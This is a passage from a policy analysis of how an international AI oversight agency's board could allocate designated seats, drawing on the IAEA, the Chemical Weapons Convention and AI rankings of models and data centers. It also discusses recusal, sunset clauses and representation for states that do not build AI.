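A few other governments could also obstruct the agency, but the rankings are a poor way to identify them. The agency would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to track AI chips. The Netherlands gets a seat on one board, for its data centers rather than its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan gets no seat on any board. Spain and Australia each get a seat on one board, although the agency could probably do its main work without them.

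The premise about information is weaker, because a seat does not oblige a government to share anything. Under the IAEA Statute, each member decides which information would help the IAEA. In AI, the most useful information belongs to companies, and a government with a seat might still decline to make them hand it over. An AI agency could address this by ranking only states that had submitted verified figures.

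Seats can also make governments less willing to share information. Designated members of an AI board would see inspectors' findings about each other's companies, so China and the United States could learn about weaknesses in each other's data centers. IAEA staff must keep industrial secrets, but governors work for their governments. An AI board would therefore have to base many decisions on summaries that left out technical details.

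The need for expertise is the weakest argument for reserved seats. Many governors in the IAEA's early years were heads of national nuclear agencies, but Chesterman notes that diplomats later took their place. The agency's staff now hold most of its technical knowledge. An AI agency could likewise hire specialists or borrow them from governments without giving those governments a vote.

The evidence suggests that the leading states would insist on a guaranteed seat. Chesterman describes the United States and China as especially wary of constraint by outside bodies. They might want more than Article VI offers, such as the veto that the superintelligence treaty would give each of them.

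The premise about ten states is the one that fails. The table shows how far the tenth state is behind the leader.

| Ranking | First | Second | Tenth | Tenth as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2023–25 | United States, 151 | China, 61 | Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (tied), 3 each | 2% |
| Data centers, 2025 | United States, 5,427 | Germany, 529 | Japan, 222 | 4% |
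| Composite index, 2024 | United States, 78.6 | China, 36.95 | Canada, 15.56 | 20% |

The tenth-ranked state is far behind the first in nuclear power as well as in AI. Sweden, tenth in nuclear generating capacity, has about 7% of the American total. But nuclear capacity declines gradually down the ranking, and third-ranked China has 57% of the American total. In notable AI models, third-ranked France has only 8% of the American total. After the first two places, the AI ranking mostly compares states that the agency needs to about the same degree.

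The IAEA's founders matched the number of seats to the facts more closely. In 1957 the Statute reserved places for five leading states, at a time when four produced substantial amounts of fissionable material. If an AI agency reserved places for two, the United States and China would cover North America and the Far East, and the board would add one state for each of the other six areas:

2 + (8 − 2) = 8 designated members

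With the IAEA's 22 elected seats, the board would have 30 members. Canada, Japan and South Korea would no longer be designated, because their areas would already have a member. Canada could not be elected either unless the agency created an elected seat for North America, which has none at the IAEA.

Designating more than two states would still help, because many of the board's hardest cases would set the United States against China, and the board would benefit from other members who could judge the technical evidence themselves. Britain, which has a government institute for testing models, is an obvious example. This justifies seats for states that are good at evaluating AI, which may not be the states that build the most of it.

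### States judging their own companies

Designated members of an AI agency's board would help decide whether their own companies had broken the agency's rules. This conflict of interest arises less often at the IAEA, because most of the states that lead in nuclear weapons accept only limited inspections and the Board's findings of non-compliance have concerned other countries. An AI agency would spend much of its time examining American and Chinese companies, so the governments with the most influence would also be under examination.

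The best reply is recusal, meaning that a government may speak about its own case but not vote on it. Article VI has no such provision, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A member of that convention can demand an inspection of another member at short notice. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision.

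The superintelligence treaty adopts these inspections but not this protection. Under its Article III, the Council approves inspections, and its decisions need consensus, so on a plain reading the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

A designated member would lose little by recusing itself. On a board of 35, recusal would remove one vote, or two if the case concerned a lab with ties to two states, such as Google DeepMind. Allies and rivals would still vote, so China and the United States would vote on cases about each other's companies. A rule that excluded every government with an interest in the outcome might leave no members to decide the case.

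The agency would also have to protect its quorum. The IAEA's Board needs two-thirds of its members, or 24 of 35, to conduct business. If recused governments and their allies left the room, twelve absences would be enough to stop the meeting. Recused members should therefore count as present.

### Seats that outlast a lead

Mayhew recounts that in the 1950s Burma warned that seats for uranium producers could lead to a "monopoly" by some countries on the Board. The record supports the worry that the same countries would keep their seats. In 1957 the IAEA's Preparatory Commission designated ten states as the most advanced in the world or in their area. All ten held designated seats in 2025–26, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor.

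An AI board that kept redesignating the same members, as the IAEA Board tends to, would soon be out of date. Ten states led the AI Index's list of notable models for 2023. Five of them (Egypt, Germany, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are missing from the list for 2025. South Korea came third in 2025, but a board that had kept its 2023 members would still exclude it because it was not among the ten that year.

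Yearly designation has not prevented this at the IAEA, so a shorter term would not help. A fixed review might help if, for example, an independent committee published a new ranking every three years and the board had to explain in writing any choice that departed from it. The review would matter most for the places below second, where the order changes fastest.

A sunset clause in the founding treaty would go further, ending all designation after ten years unless the members voted to renew it. Under Article VI, designated members keep their privilege if other governments do nothing, and that inaction can last a long time, as the 1999 amendment shows. With a sunset clause, the designated members would have to win a vote to keep their privilege.

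However, a seat with an expiry date is a weaker guarantee. The United States or China might refuse to join on those terms, or threaten to leave as the date approached. The clause would be easier for them to accept if renewal required a simple majority rather than two-thirds. The treaty could also exempt the first two seats, since the case for them is the strongest and the least likely to change within ten years.

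### Whether a seat would reward racing

If a seat depends on building powerful models, governments have one more reason to build them, which is an awkward incentive for an agency concerned with safety. The effect on the leading countries would be negligible, because private investors already put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into American AI, and nobody would add much to that to gain one vote in 35.

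The incentive is stronger near the bottom of the top ten. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates each qualified with three notable models in three years, and Egypt fell one model short. A government could close that gap by paying for a model or two, which would distort the ranking more than it would create a dangerous race.

Ranking states by their AI models would be a bigger problem for an agency that restricted frontier training. The superintelligence treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so its members could not lawfully raise their rank by building larger models. The ranking would either stay as it was when the treaty was signed or reward states for finding ways around the ban.

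Counting safety capacity would improve the incentive, because states would rise in the ranking by getting better at testing AI. But a ranking based only on safety work might leave out a state whose consent the agency needs. One solution is for the United States and China to qualify through their models and compute, and the other designated states through their ability to test AI. This would also fit the argument for having technically competent members outside the main rivalry.

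The agency could limit the credit for compute as well. Once a state had enough to train or test a leading model, more compute would not raise its rank. The threshold would have to rise with the technology, or too many states would reach it.

### States that use AI but do not build it

AI will affect workers, elections and security in countries that have no frontier developer. At WAICO's launch in Shanghai, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Designated seats appear to conflict with this principle because they are reserved for technologically advanced states.

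On a board copied from the IAEA's, designated members could not outvote the others, who would hold 22 of the 35 seats. If the agency designated eight states on a board of 30, those eight could not even block a budget.

The main disadvantage is that most states would rarely be on the board. At the IAEA's rate of about one term every fifteen years, several generations of AI systems could be released and replaced before a government had a vote on any of them.

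Seats added for areas are only a partial remedy, because the board fills them by technical rank. The state with the most data centers in Africa may have little in common with neighbours that have almost none. The agency could let each area elect the state that fills its seat, and keep the technical test for the states that lead worldwide. Some of the elected states might contribute less expertise.

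WAICO offers these governments a vote at every Council session, but only four of the nineteen states in the worked example (Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa) are on its August list of members. Its members can set common policies for using AI, but they have no say over what American developers build.

More elected seats would bring other governments onto the board more often. To give each of the 168 states without a designated seat a two-year term every eight years, as in 1973, the agency would need 42 elected seats (168 × 2 ÷ 8). With thirteen designated members, the board would have 55 members, more than the IAEA's members have ever seriously considered. A board of that size could delegate urgent inspections to a smaller committee, but governments would then have to agree on its members.
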